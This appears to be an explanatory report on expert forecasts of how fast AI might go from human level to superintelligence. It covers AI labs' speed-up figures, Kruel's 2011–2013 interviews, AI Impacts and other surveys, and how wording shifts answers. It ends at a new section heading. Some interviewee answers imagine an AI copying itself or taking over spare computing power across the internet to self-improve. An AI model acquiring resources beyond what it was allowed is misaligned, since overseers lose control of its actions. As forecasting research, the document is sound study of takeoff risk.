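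All of these records come from companies where people still choose the goals and do part of the research. If AI took over the rest, progress might speed up because the work would no longer have to wait for people. It might also slow down, if progress had depended on human judgement about which experiments to run, or if the extra AI researchers had too few chips to test their ideas. A year of research done jointly by people and AI provides little evidence about which would happen.

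In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they measure it, so that outsiders can assess whether an intelligence explosion is likely. METR saw estimates of this kind at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

The companies also have an interest in appearing to move fast, because investors may value a company more highly if they believe its AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic released its figures on AI-written code days after it filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited.

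But Anthropic also had a reason to report a figure below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged that it already had.

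OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage by publishing its loss record, since competitors can now see more clearly how advanced its models are. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how far they advance their models until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but warned that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would encourage companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, and the loss record would then understate how fast their models were improving.

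## The 2011–2013 interviews that asked for hours, days and five years

Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked researchers how quickly a human-level AI could improve itself. Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020) dates the published answers to 2011–2013, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees. The probabilities they gave for rapid self-improvement ranged from zero to near certainty, partly because they were answering different questions.

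### How Kruel chose people

Kruel sent unsolicited e-mails and had no set method for choosing whom to ask. He said he wrote to everyone who was famous in the field or listed on Wikipedia, people who had written relevant papers, people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", people his readers suggested, and people whose websites any of these people linked to. One reader proposed Abram Demski because Demski wrote brilliant comments on LessWrong and was being paid to help design a self-improving AI. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who never replied. He published every answer he had permission to publish.

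AI Impacts sorted 27 of the interviewees by profession. Ten worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, and 13 did other AI research. One was a futurist and three were none of these. In *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (2011), Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, described the AGI movement as still marginal within AI. People from that movement therefore made up a far larger share of Kruel's interviewees than of the field.

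### Three versions of the question

Kruel changed the wording as the series went on.

| Version | Starting point | End point | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (June 2011) | A "human level" AI, or one below that level | "Massive superhuman intelligence" | Hours or days |
| Second | A human-level AI running at human speed, with a 100-gigabit internet connection | "Massive superhuman intelligence" | Hours, days, less than five years |
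| Third | An AI with professional human-level competence at general reasoning, including science, mathematics, engineering and programming | "Vastly superhuman capabilities" | Hours, days, less than five years |

Some copies of the second version give the connection as "100 GB", which is an amount of data, not a speed. The error hardly matters, because a mind running at human speed could use almost none of that data or speed. The third version had no condition about speed or the internet. Kruel later allowed the AI's competence to be "better, perhaps unevenly", and XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* preserves that edit.

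The second version contained two questions. In the main sentence, Kruel asked whether the AI would "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence". In a more formal restatement below it, he asked for the probability of "superhuman intelligence", leaving out "massive" and without saying that the AI had to improve itself. An AI that human engineers had improved would count under the restatement but not under the main sentence.

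The choice of periods also limits what we can learn from the answers. A rise that took three weeks and one that took four years would both count as "less than five years", and most of the growth models and simulations of takeoff give results within that range.

### The answers

Kruel posted interviews with 28 people on LessWrong. Nine of them gave figures for the question about speed. A dash means the person gave no separate figure for that period.

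| Interviewee | Hours | Days | Less than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Michael Littman | Near zero | Near zero | 1% |
| Abram Demski | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Demski, if the AI copies itself or gains processing power | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Tim Finin | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero | Zero |
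| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Eray Ozkural | – | – | 10% |
| Richard Carrier, if the AI existed "tomorrow" | Near zero | Near zero | At least 33% |
| Carrier, if it first existed 50 years later | – | At least 90% | – |

The other 19 answered mainly in words or did not answer.

| Interviewee | Answer |
|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "High for the next few decades" (for hours or days) |
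| Richard Loosemore | Near certainty, unless the AI's builders use "dumb techniques" |
| Hector Levesque | "Good", because the AI should learn what people know more quickly |
| J. Storrs Hall | Out of reach in 1970, probably trivial in 2050 |
| Paul Cohen | Days, weeks or months for a system that understood what it read |
| Shane Legg | "Could be very fast, could be impossible" |
| Kevin Korb | About zero if people build the AI by copying a brain; otherwise hard to guess |
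| Laurent Orseau | Relatively slow progress and no sudden explosion |
| Donald Loveland | Unsure what Kruel meant, but guessed some years of processing |
| David Plaisted | "A far out possibility", since robots would have to build or modify hardware |
| John Tromp | No figure; the AI would need plenty of real-life interaction |
| William Uther | Unlikely for all three periods |
| Pei Wang | Not convinced that it is possible at all |
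| Stan Franklin | "Essentially zero" (for hours or days) |
| Peter Bentley | "It won't happen" |
| Peter Gacs | Did not believe in the "sci-fi scenario" behind the question |
| Leo Pape | Did not know what "massive superhuman intelligence" was or how to measure it |
| Michael Dyer and Alan Bundy | No direct answer |

### Nilsson's different question

Nilsson's 50% probability of a rise within days refers to a different event from the one Kruel asked about. He had already replaced "human-level" with his "employment test", which was whether an AI could do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do. In answering the question about speed, he assumed that Kruel meant some time during this century and that the same test measured superhuman intelligence.

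An AI that does 80% of jobs as well as people already passes that test. Nilsson may have meant a machine that goes on to do the remaining jobs, or one that does all jobs better, but neither would have to be far more capable than the best scientists. His figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of superintelligence.

Some readers found it odd that Nilsson gave a 90% chance of superhuman AI within five years but only a 0.01% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if he was picturing a very capable workforce. Another reader pointed out that the employment test depends on how one counts jobs. Occupations could count equally or in proportion to how many people do them, and a job such as holding a door open might count too.

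### Reasons that turned on computing power

Demski thought intelligence combined processing power and knowledge. An AI would keep gaining knowledge over its internet connection, but it could not give itself more processing power by rewriting its software. It might therefore become superhuman within five years, "but not massively". His near-zero probability for five years answers the main wording of Kruel's question, which included "massive". The restatement left that word out, so Demski's reasoning implies a higher probability under it.

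The near-zero figures also apply to a case that Demski seems to have thought unlikely. In answer to another question, he gave a 0.9 chance that a human-level AI would work out how to use spare computing power on the internet. Multiplying that by his 90% gives about an 80% chance that it would become massively superhuman within five years. Demski did not make this calculation, and he called his numbers very rough. But quoting only his first answer makes him look far more sceptical than he was.

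Demski imagined an AI running on a single machine or a small network, so gaining even a small fraction of the world's computers would multiply its resources enormously. A leading AI company could increase its computing resources at most about tenfold by using outside machines, so his higher figures are a poor guide to an AI that starts out at such a company.

Taken literally, Kruel's condition that the AI runs at human speed almost rules out a rise within hours. Without copies of itself, such an AI is equivalent to one more researcher and does about a day's work in eight hours. Uther asked why, if a laboratory of 50 researchers is more intelligent than one person, laboratories had not already designed smarter and smarter laboratories. An anonymous researcher observed that many people of human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without producing even one machine equal to a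 person. These are good arguments against a rapid rise by a single AI at human speed, but they are much weaker against millions of fast copies, because no laboratory has ever had a workforce like that.

Ozkural, a computer scientist, expected faster chips alone to make the AI 20 to 30 times as fast as a person within five years. That would require chip speed to double every 12 to 14 months. He took "vastly" to mean a thousand times faster, which would require a doubling every six months, and gave this a 10% chance because of physical bottlenecks. He also warned that exponential growth in speed might bring only linear growth in intelligence.

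Hall and Carrier both made versions of the hardware overhang argument, in which the speed of improvement depends on when human-level AI arrives. Hall, an independent scientist who wrote about machine ethics, noted that all the world's computers in 1970 might have been just enough to run one human-level program, with no computing power left to improve it. He expected that by 2050 computing would be extremely cheap and the necessary algorithms probably free to download. Carrier, a writer who supported the Singularity Institute (as Yudkowsky's group was then called), thought that an AI built straight away would have to wait for people to manufacture circuits, extend its computers, supply power and fix faults. Fifty years later, cheap automation might do all of this in one room. Neither case was Carrier's own forecast, since he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

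### Reasons that turned on experiments

Littman made the fullest case in the series that an AI would need to experiment with the world. He raised his estimate to 1% for the longest period because five years "is enough for some experimentation". Tromp, a computer scientist known for his work on the game of Go, gave only one reason, the need for real-life interaction. Carrier argued that once an AI knew everything a human design team knew, more reading would not make it cleverer. It would have to redesign its software or circuits, then test and debug the result, and testing, he said, takes time however fast the AI thinks.

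Hall thought that most scientific research was limited by resources rather than by intelligence, so smarter researchers would still be limited by them. Uther applied the same idea to social skills. An AI with unlimited computing power could plan perfectly once it had a model of human behaviour, but it could build that model only by interacting with people. It might talk to everyone on the planet at once, but some parts of learning about a system have to happen in sequence.

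Anderson, who ran a small AI company, went further. She said that programming is 1% understanding programming and 99% understanding the complicated reality a program has to deal with. She also thought that the purpose of intelligence is prediction, and that adding many AIs would make the world harder to predict, so extra computing power would bring little benefit. Her objection would apply to an AI at any speed, which explains the 0.00%. The objection does not fit AI research very well, because a system can often measure whether a new training method works without understanding much about the world outside the computer.

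### Reasons that turned on software and people

Orseau, who worked on the theory of general AI, compared the problem to working out how long people would take to make a human brain vastly better if they suddenly found a way to copy a whole one into a computer. He expected slow progress, because any easy improvement would probably have evolved already and hardware would get better only at its usual rate. But he said a digital mind might benefit from things a brain cannot easily do, such as copying itself or extending its memory.

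Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, gave a rise to superintelligence almost no chance if engineers built the AI by recording a brain in fine detail, since they could do that without understanding how the brain worked. If they built it through breakthroughs in design, he expected a "Singularity" to follow, though he could not guess its speed. Orseau's argument is therefore strongest for AI copied from a brain, which Korb also thought would not take off. Today's AI is somewhere in between. Researchers only partly understand trained weights, but they designed the training procedure, which natural selection has not already perfected, and they have improved it quickly.

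Hayes, who worked on how computers represent knowledge, objected that nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification. He also said that a program remains the same program after it learns something, just as people become better informed by learning but no more intelligent. His first point is out of date, since the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems have improved their scores by rewriting their own scaffolds. His second is a good reply to Levesque, who thought the chances were good because an AI could learn what people know faster than they did. Catching up with human knowledge would not by itself take an AI far beyond human ability.

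Cohen, who studied how machines might acquire language, was quite sure that any machine able to read and understand would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. He thought reading with understanding was the hardest step and still well out of reach. Language models can now summarise research papers and answer questions about them, but none has made itself superintelligent within months of learning to do this. Cohen could argue that they do not understand text in the sense he meant, but that would make his prediction hard to test.

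Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that once a human-level AI existed, the team that understood how it worked would be more likely than the AI itself to scale it up to something significantly superhuman. AI companies now do something similar when their teams scale up their models. On this view, a superintelligence could arrive soon after human-level AI even if the first human-level system never modified itself. Legg thought the superhuman machine would probably then improve itself, but he did not know how fast, because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from additional computing power.

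Schmidhuber's confidence rested largely on his own research, including the still theoretical Gödel machine, and he said that some of this work seemed "almost there". Carl Shulman, who studied risks from AI, suggested in the comments that researchers working on general AI tend to overrate their own methods, assuming that no other techniques will ever exist and that theirs will succeed or fail within a few decades. Shulman was writing about predictions of when AI would arrive, but the same tendency could affect estimates of how fast it would improve itself.

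### Criticism at the time

Readers began criticising the questions before Kruel had sent them. He posted a draft e-mail to Minsky in the LessWrong thread *help writing marvin minsky*. The draft included a long passage about the Singularity Institute and a question asking whether Minsky agreed that risks from AI "have to be taken very seriously". Kruel removed the passage and the question after readers warned that the passage would influence Minsky's estimates and that few people would tell a stranger they did not take risks seriously.

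One reader also objected that in the usual argument for a very fast takeoff, the AI is already well above human level, and people lose the ability to stop it after weeks or months. In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the line between a fast takeoff and a less dramatic one was most often two years. Kruel replied that he had not read the debate. He had taken the scenario from Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who rejected it. Goertzel had written that only people associated with the Singularity Institute believed a toddler-level AI might modify itself into a massive superintelligence.

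Kruel was therefore asking about the fast-takeoff view as an opponent had described it. Another reader later doubted that anyone held the view Kruel asked about, because Yudkowsky had predicted a sudden rise only "at some point" in the development of AI. Someone could give Kruel a figure near zero and still agree with Yudkowsky that a more capable AI would improve itself very quickly.

After the first interviews with the second version, readers again complained about "human-level". Some suggested asking about an AI as good as people at improving its own source code, but others wanted to know whether that meant an average programmer or the best one. For the third version, Kruel listed four skills instead. One reader thought the answers improved a lot, but the change did not produce more figures for speed. Of the 11 people who answered this version, only Anderson, Ozkural and Korb gave one,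 and Korb's applied only to copied brains. Many people were more willing to estimate the arrival of human-level AI than its speed of improvement, and AI Impacts found 20 full answers to Kruel's question about arrival dates.

Kruel also collected replies from 11 people who declined to answer or did not want him to publish what they said. One, a roboticist, avoided speculation. Another's employer forbade such interviews, and a third considered the subject a waste of time. Another supported asking only well-informed experts for probabilities and did not feel qualified to give any in public. After reading readers' comments on the interviews, one interviewee remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Such comments may have discouraged others from taking part.

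At a reader's suggestion, Kruel added a question about whether the interviewee knew certain theories of ideal AI design, including Gödel machines. The reader hoped it would make people less dismissive of self-improvement, but admitted that a scientific survey would have to test whether the question changed the answers. Kruel did not test this. He also wanted both to measure awareness of risks from AI and to raise it, and these aims conflicted. Under the interview with Franklin, he wrote that the point of asking was "to make those people think about risks from AI".

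Shulman worried that this could backfire, because a short e-mail from a stranger could not explain the arguments properly, and researchers irritated by it might be less willing to consider a better account later. Others said that Kruel did not understand the Singularity Institute's claims and wrote like a crank. Kruel answered that he had asked the institute for advice on replying to researchers, and that its director had listed the interviews among useful projects for volunteers.

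The argument continued on the wiki page about the series. The edit history in LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* shows that someone inserted the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" and that they were gone in a later version. In LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel defended the questions as "neutral and to the point" and noted that he had twice asked readers to refine them and had changed them both times. Because of these changes, early and late interviewees answered different questions.

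### Why an average would mislead

Seven people gave date-independent figures for all three periods: Nilsson, Littman, Demski, Finin, Rohrer, Hayes and Anderson. If we count "near zero" as zero and "below 1%" as 1%, their average for a rise within five years is 13%. The average falls to 0.5% without Nilsson, who used a different test, and rises to 26% if we keep Nilsson and use Demski's second answer. The median is 1% for all seven and 0.5% without Nilsson. With Nilsson included, it is 1% whichever of Demski's answers we use, even though his estimate rises from near zero to 90% when the AI gets more processing power.

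The median also leaves out most of the people who expected a fast rise. Schmidhuber, Loosemore and Levesque answered in words, while several of the strongest sceptics gave numbers at or near zero. An average of the numbers therefore understates how much the whole group expected a fast rise.

The answers were also neither independent nor carefully considered. Rohrer had been reading the published interviews before he replied, and Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Franklin called his responses "half-baked", Nilsson said his might be hasty, and Rohrer called his wild guesses. Littman, who had run a similar survey of his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, thought such surveys were better evidence of researchers' state of mind than of the future.

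The interviewees' explanations are more informative than their figures, and they show more agreement. Demski, Hall and Carrier appear far apart in the tables, but all three expected a fast rise if the AI had plenty of cheap computing power and a much slower one if it did not. Littman, Tromp and Carrier all thought testing would take time that faster thinking could not save. Only Nilsson, Schmidhuber and Loosemore clearly thought that an AI built within the next few decades was likely to become a superintelligence within hours or days, and Loosemore said this depended on how people built it.

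## Later surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Kruel changed his questions as he went along, but other researchers have put the same questions to dozens, hundreds and eventually thousands of people. In the large surveys, respondents estimated how soon superintelligence, or much faster technological progress, would follow human-level AI, regardless of whether humans or AIs did the work. None of these surveys repeated Kruel's question about a single AI modifying itself.

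### Conference polls, 2011 to 2013

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports a poll taken that January at a conference on machine intelligence run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thirty-five people responded, a response rate of about 41%. The poll defined human-level AI as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

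The poll asked which milestone would make respondents expect human-level AI within five years, but not how fast superintelligence would follow. Answers ranged from rat-level intelligence to "An AI that is a human level AI researcher". Measuring a takeoff from that last milestone instead of from human-level AI could therefore make it up to five years longer. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and its respondents self-selected.

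For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to fill in an online form in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that an AI would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within 30 years.

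| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall median estimate of a 75% chance within 30 years is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and were much more confident than the rest. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the survey on these grounds, noting that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to run. Müller and Bostrom had tried to reach doubters by asking people in the invitation to reply "even (or especially) if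 you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but 71 of the 100 most cited authors did not reply.

Most of the probability falls between the second year and the thirtieth, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected superintelligence to take three years or 29. The starting point is also low, because an AI that matches a typical person in most professions may still be a mediocre scientist. And any route to superintelligence counts, including decades of work by human engineers.

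### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, which avoided Müller and Bostrom's reliance on their own audiences. For the first survey, in 2016, it contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 replies (22%), according to Slate Star Codex (2017). The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before, offered each person $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. To keep the form short, they put each question about takeoff to a random group of about 300.

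The table gives the median answers to questions about what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
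| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

This starting point is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's, which should make a rise within two years more likely, but the end point is also higher, which should make it less likely. The median probability of a rise within two years was 10% in both surveys. Perhaps the two differences cancelled out, or respondents paid little attention to the definitions and used a round number to mean "unlikely".

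The answers also barely changed while forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive changed a great deal. The year by which researchers gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the two. Rapid progress evidently persuaded researchers that such machines would come sooner, but not that superintelligence would follow more quickly.

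In their most quoted question, Grace and colleagues asked how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general, including AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. In 2023, 53% of respondents thought the argument at least about as likely as not to be correct. The middle option covered 41–60%, so the 53% includes anyone who thought the argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

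The question is about technology as a whole, not just AI. A tenfold speed-up would mean a decade's worth of new medicines, materials and machines every year. It could come from millions of AIs working alongside people in laboratories and factories, without any AI rewriting its own code. Conversely, one AI could become superintelligent in a week while clinical trials and construction still slowed other technology. Respondents treated the two outcomes differently, giving explosive progress within 30 years a median of 80% and vastly superhuman AI 60%, as the table shows. The question also uses the word "could", so a person can agree with it without expecting a loop to have this effect.

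Grace and colleagues also asked how halving each input to AI research would have affected AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least. This fits the view that limited compute would hold back an AI workforce. But opinions varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

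The 2023 survey appears to be the newest in the series. By January 2026, AI Impacts had posted a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a guide to the survey's methods on its blog, but no later survey.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys of this kind record a number but not the reasoning behind it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They had invited 182. They found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improvement and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, who were asked to suggest colleagues who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and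 five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

The interviewers followed a list of 14 questions but could ask for more detail. They described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They asked the researchers they interviewed whether they expected this.

Field and colleagues do not report how many said yes, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many of the researchers must have taken the danger seriously while doubting that growth would be explosive. Naming this risk does not imply expecting fast growth, because a slow loop could also be dangerous.

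Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought change would be gradual and visible, with no day when somebody suddenly "gets it working".

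The interviewees explained the split in different ways. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and one warned that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split also arises partly because people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and because the companies need to impress investors. The faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 favours the company researchers' view of the near future, but it does not settle the argument about an intelligence explosion.

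Researchers named compute as a bottleneck most often, in 11 interviews. Some regarded it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, and others as a physical limit on explosive growth. Five named data. In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished running experiments from having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was judging ideas, since a model can produce any number of them but someone must pick the few worth testing. One company researcher thought self-improvement becomes possible only once a model can reliably rank its own answers, after which human time "will drop out" as a constraint.

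A simple count of sceptics can leave out much of what they think. One of them, a PhD student, doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changed the direction of the field, but expected AI to make pretraining significantly more efficient within one or two years.

The sample is small and not random, so the counts are a poor guide to opinion in the field. One author coded the themes alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts by position for the comparisons between groups. The interviews are more useful as a list of obstacles that AI researchers expect.

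### Panels on the pace of AI research

Forecasting panels ask about events that somebody can later check. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, whether AI progress would triple in speed. The study defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

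The AI forecasters gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Supposing that AI had beaten people at the day-long problems in RE-Bench made little difference, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. The disagreement about acceleration was therefore more about whether AI would soon be able to do long research projects than about what would follow if it could.

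The institute's main project is far larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In a late 2025 survey on AI research and development, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of 15 hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score meant solving only five problems, so this one miss proves little.

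The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made the following spring, of a different measure of progress, METR's time horizon. In these forecasts, the time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes, just short of the year-end forecast. In the same survey, the median expert expected that, if most panellists agreed before 2100 that AGI existed, they would do so in 2050.

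Neither of these surveys forecasts how long superintelligence would take to follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports an indirect comparison. Experts expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, or around 4% if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. At 4%, the economy would double in 18 years instead of 28, which is a large change but far smaller than the tenfold acceleration in the AI Impacts question. But the "rapid" scenario falls short of superintelligence, so the forecast does not directly contradict the AI researchers.

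### How the question changes the answer

Researchers have found that the form of a question often changes the answers by more than the differences people want to measure. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance that AI would reach a milestone within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's.

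On takeoff, Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both asked only for the probability of superintelligence within a fixed number of years, a form of question that tends to produce later dates. A respondent who gave a 60% chance within 30 years might have named a surprisingly early date if asked for the year in which the chance reached 50%. Nobody has asked the question this way in a large survey of AI researchers.

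Asking about occupations instead of tasks can have an even bigger effect. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year gap. They had asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before asking about all occupations, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

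Conditional questions raise a different problem, because people imagine the condition being met in different circumstances. Someone told to assume human-level AI may picture it arriving in 2030, when chips are scarce, or in 2090, when there are enormous numbers of them. Richard Carrier, one of Kruel's interviewees, expected a much faster rise if the AI came later. A survey that doesn't specify a date therefore combines answers that assume early arrival with answers that assume late arrival.

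The LEAP organisers produced an unintended example of how wording can change what a number means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They had actually asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with worked examples why the answers should differ. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then

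0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So an expert who thinks the chance is 23% should answer 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published 23% probably mixes two quantities. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about votes, arguing that the organisers can score such forecasts in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid".

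### Missing replies and hidden camps

Low response rates make these results less certain. If 15% of researchers reply and 53% of those think the argument for an intelligence explosion is at least about as likely as not to be correct, the true share among everyone contacted could in principle be anything from 8% to 93%. The real uncertainty is much smaller, because Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. Müller and Bostrom's survey had no such safeguard against selection bias, since many of their respondents had chosen to attend a conference on AGI.

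A median can also describe a view that few people hold. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the answers for 30 years had a median of 75% and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 35 percentage points. Answers between 0% and 100% that form a single peak cannot have a standard deviation above about 33 points, so these answers must have formed at least two clusters.

METR's pilot shows a split between two groups more clearly. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the AI forecasters' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. If the two groups' answers did not overlap, a single median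 for everyone would have fallen among the superforecasters' answers because they outnumbered the AI forecasters ten to eight.

### What experts can know about a takeoff

AI researchers have a mixed record on forecasts that can now be checked. Respondents at the 2011 conference gave IBM's Watson a median 64.5% chance of beating the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Watson won a month later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts made a year ahead were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

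AI researchers predicted one big advance in mathematics much less accurately. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one about three years later, in the 88 hours of work that Patel describes. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. The experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2040, with the top quarter giving at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%.

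The 27-year forecast is a reason to distrust low probabilities of sudden progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, which also depends on chips, experiments and work that is harder to check. Forecasters can learn from their errors about benchmarks because new results arrive every few weeks. But no AI has yet gone from human level to superintelligence, so they can't check whether their estimates of takeoff speed run too high or too low.

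Surveying more AI researchers does not correct the errors they share. Averaging cancels out independent errors, but AI researchers have read the same few arguments and have the same experience of how long a training run takes. If that experience is a poor guide to research done by millions of AIs, thousands of researchers will be wrong in the same direction. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

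The surveys show that many ordinary AI researchers take the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously, but that the median researcher has consistently thought a rise from human-level AI to superintelligence within two years unlikely. The surveys are less reliable for telling a 10% chance from a 30% one, because answers vary so much with the wording of the questions. Researchers know most about the parts of the question closest to their own work, such as how many experiments a new idea needs and what current models get wrong. They can also say what would change their minds. One industry researcher told Field and colleagues that they would be swayed by a model that could judge research ideas in a field whose papers it had not been trained on.

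## Dated forecasts and how they were made

The surveys asked researchers for a single probability. Some forecasters instead divide the rise to superintelligence into stages and estimate each separately, so critics can see which estimate they disagree with.

### Building a forecast from milestones

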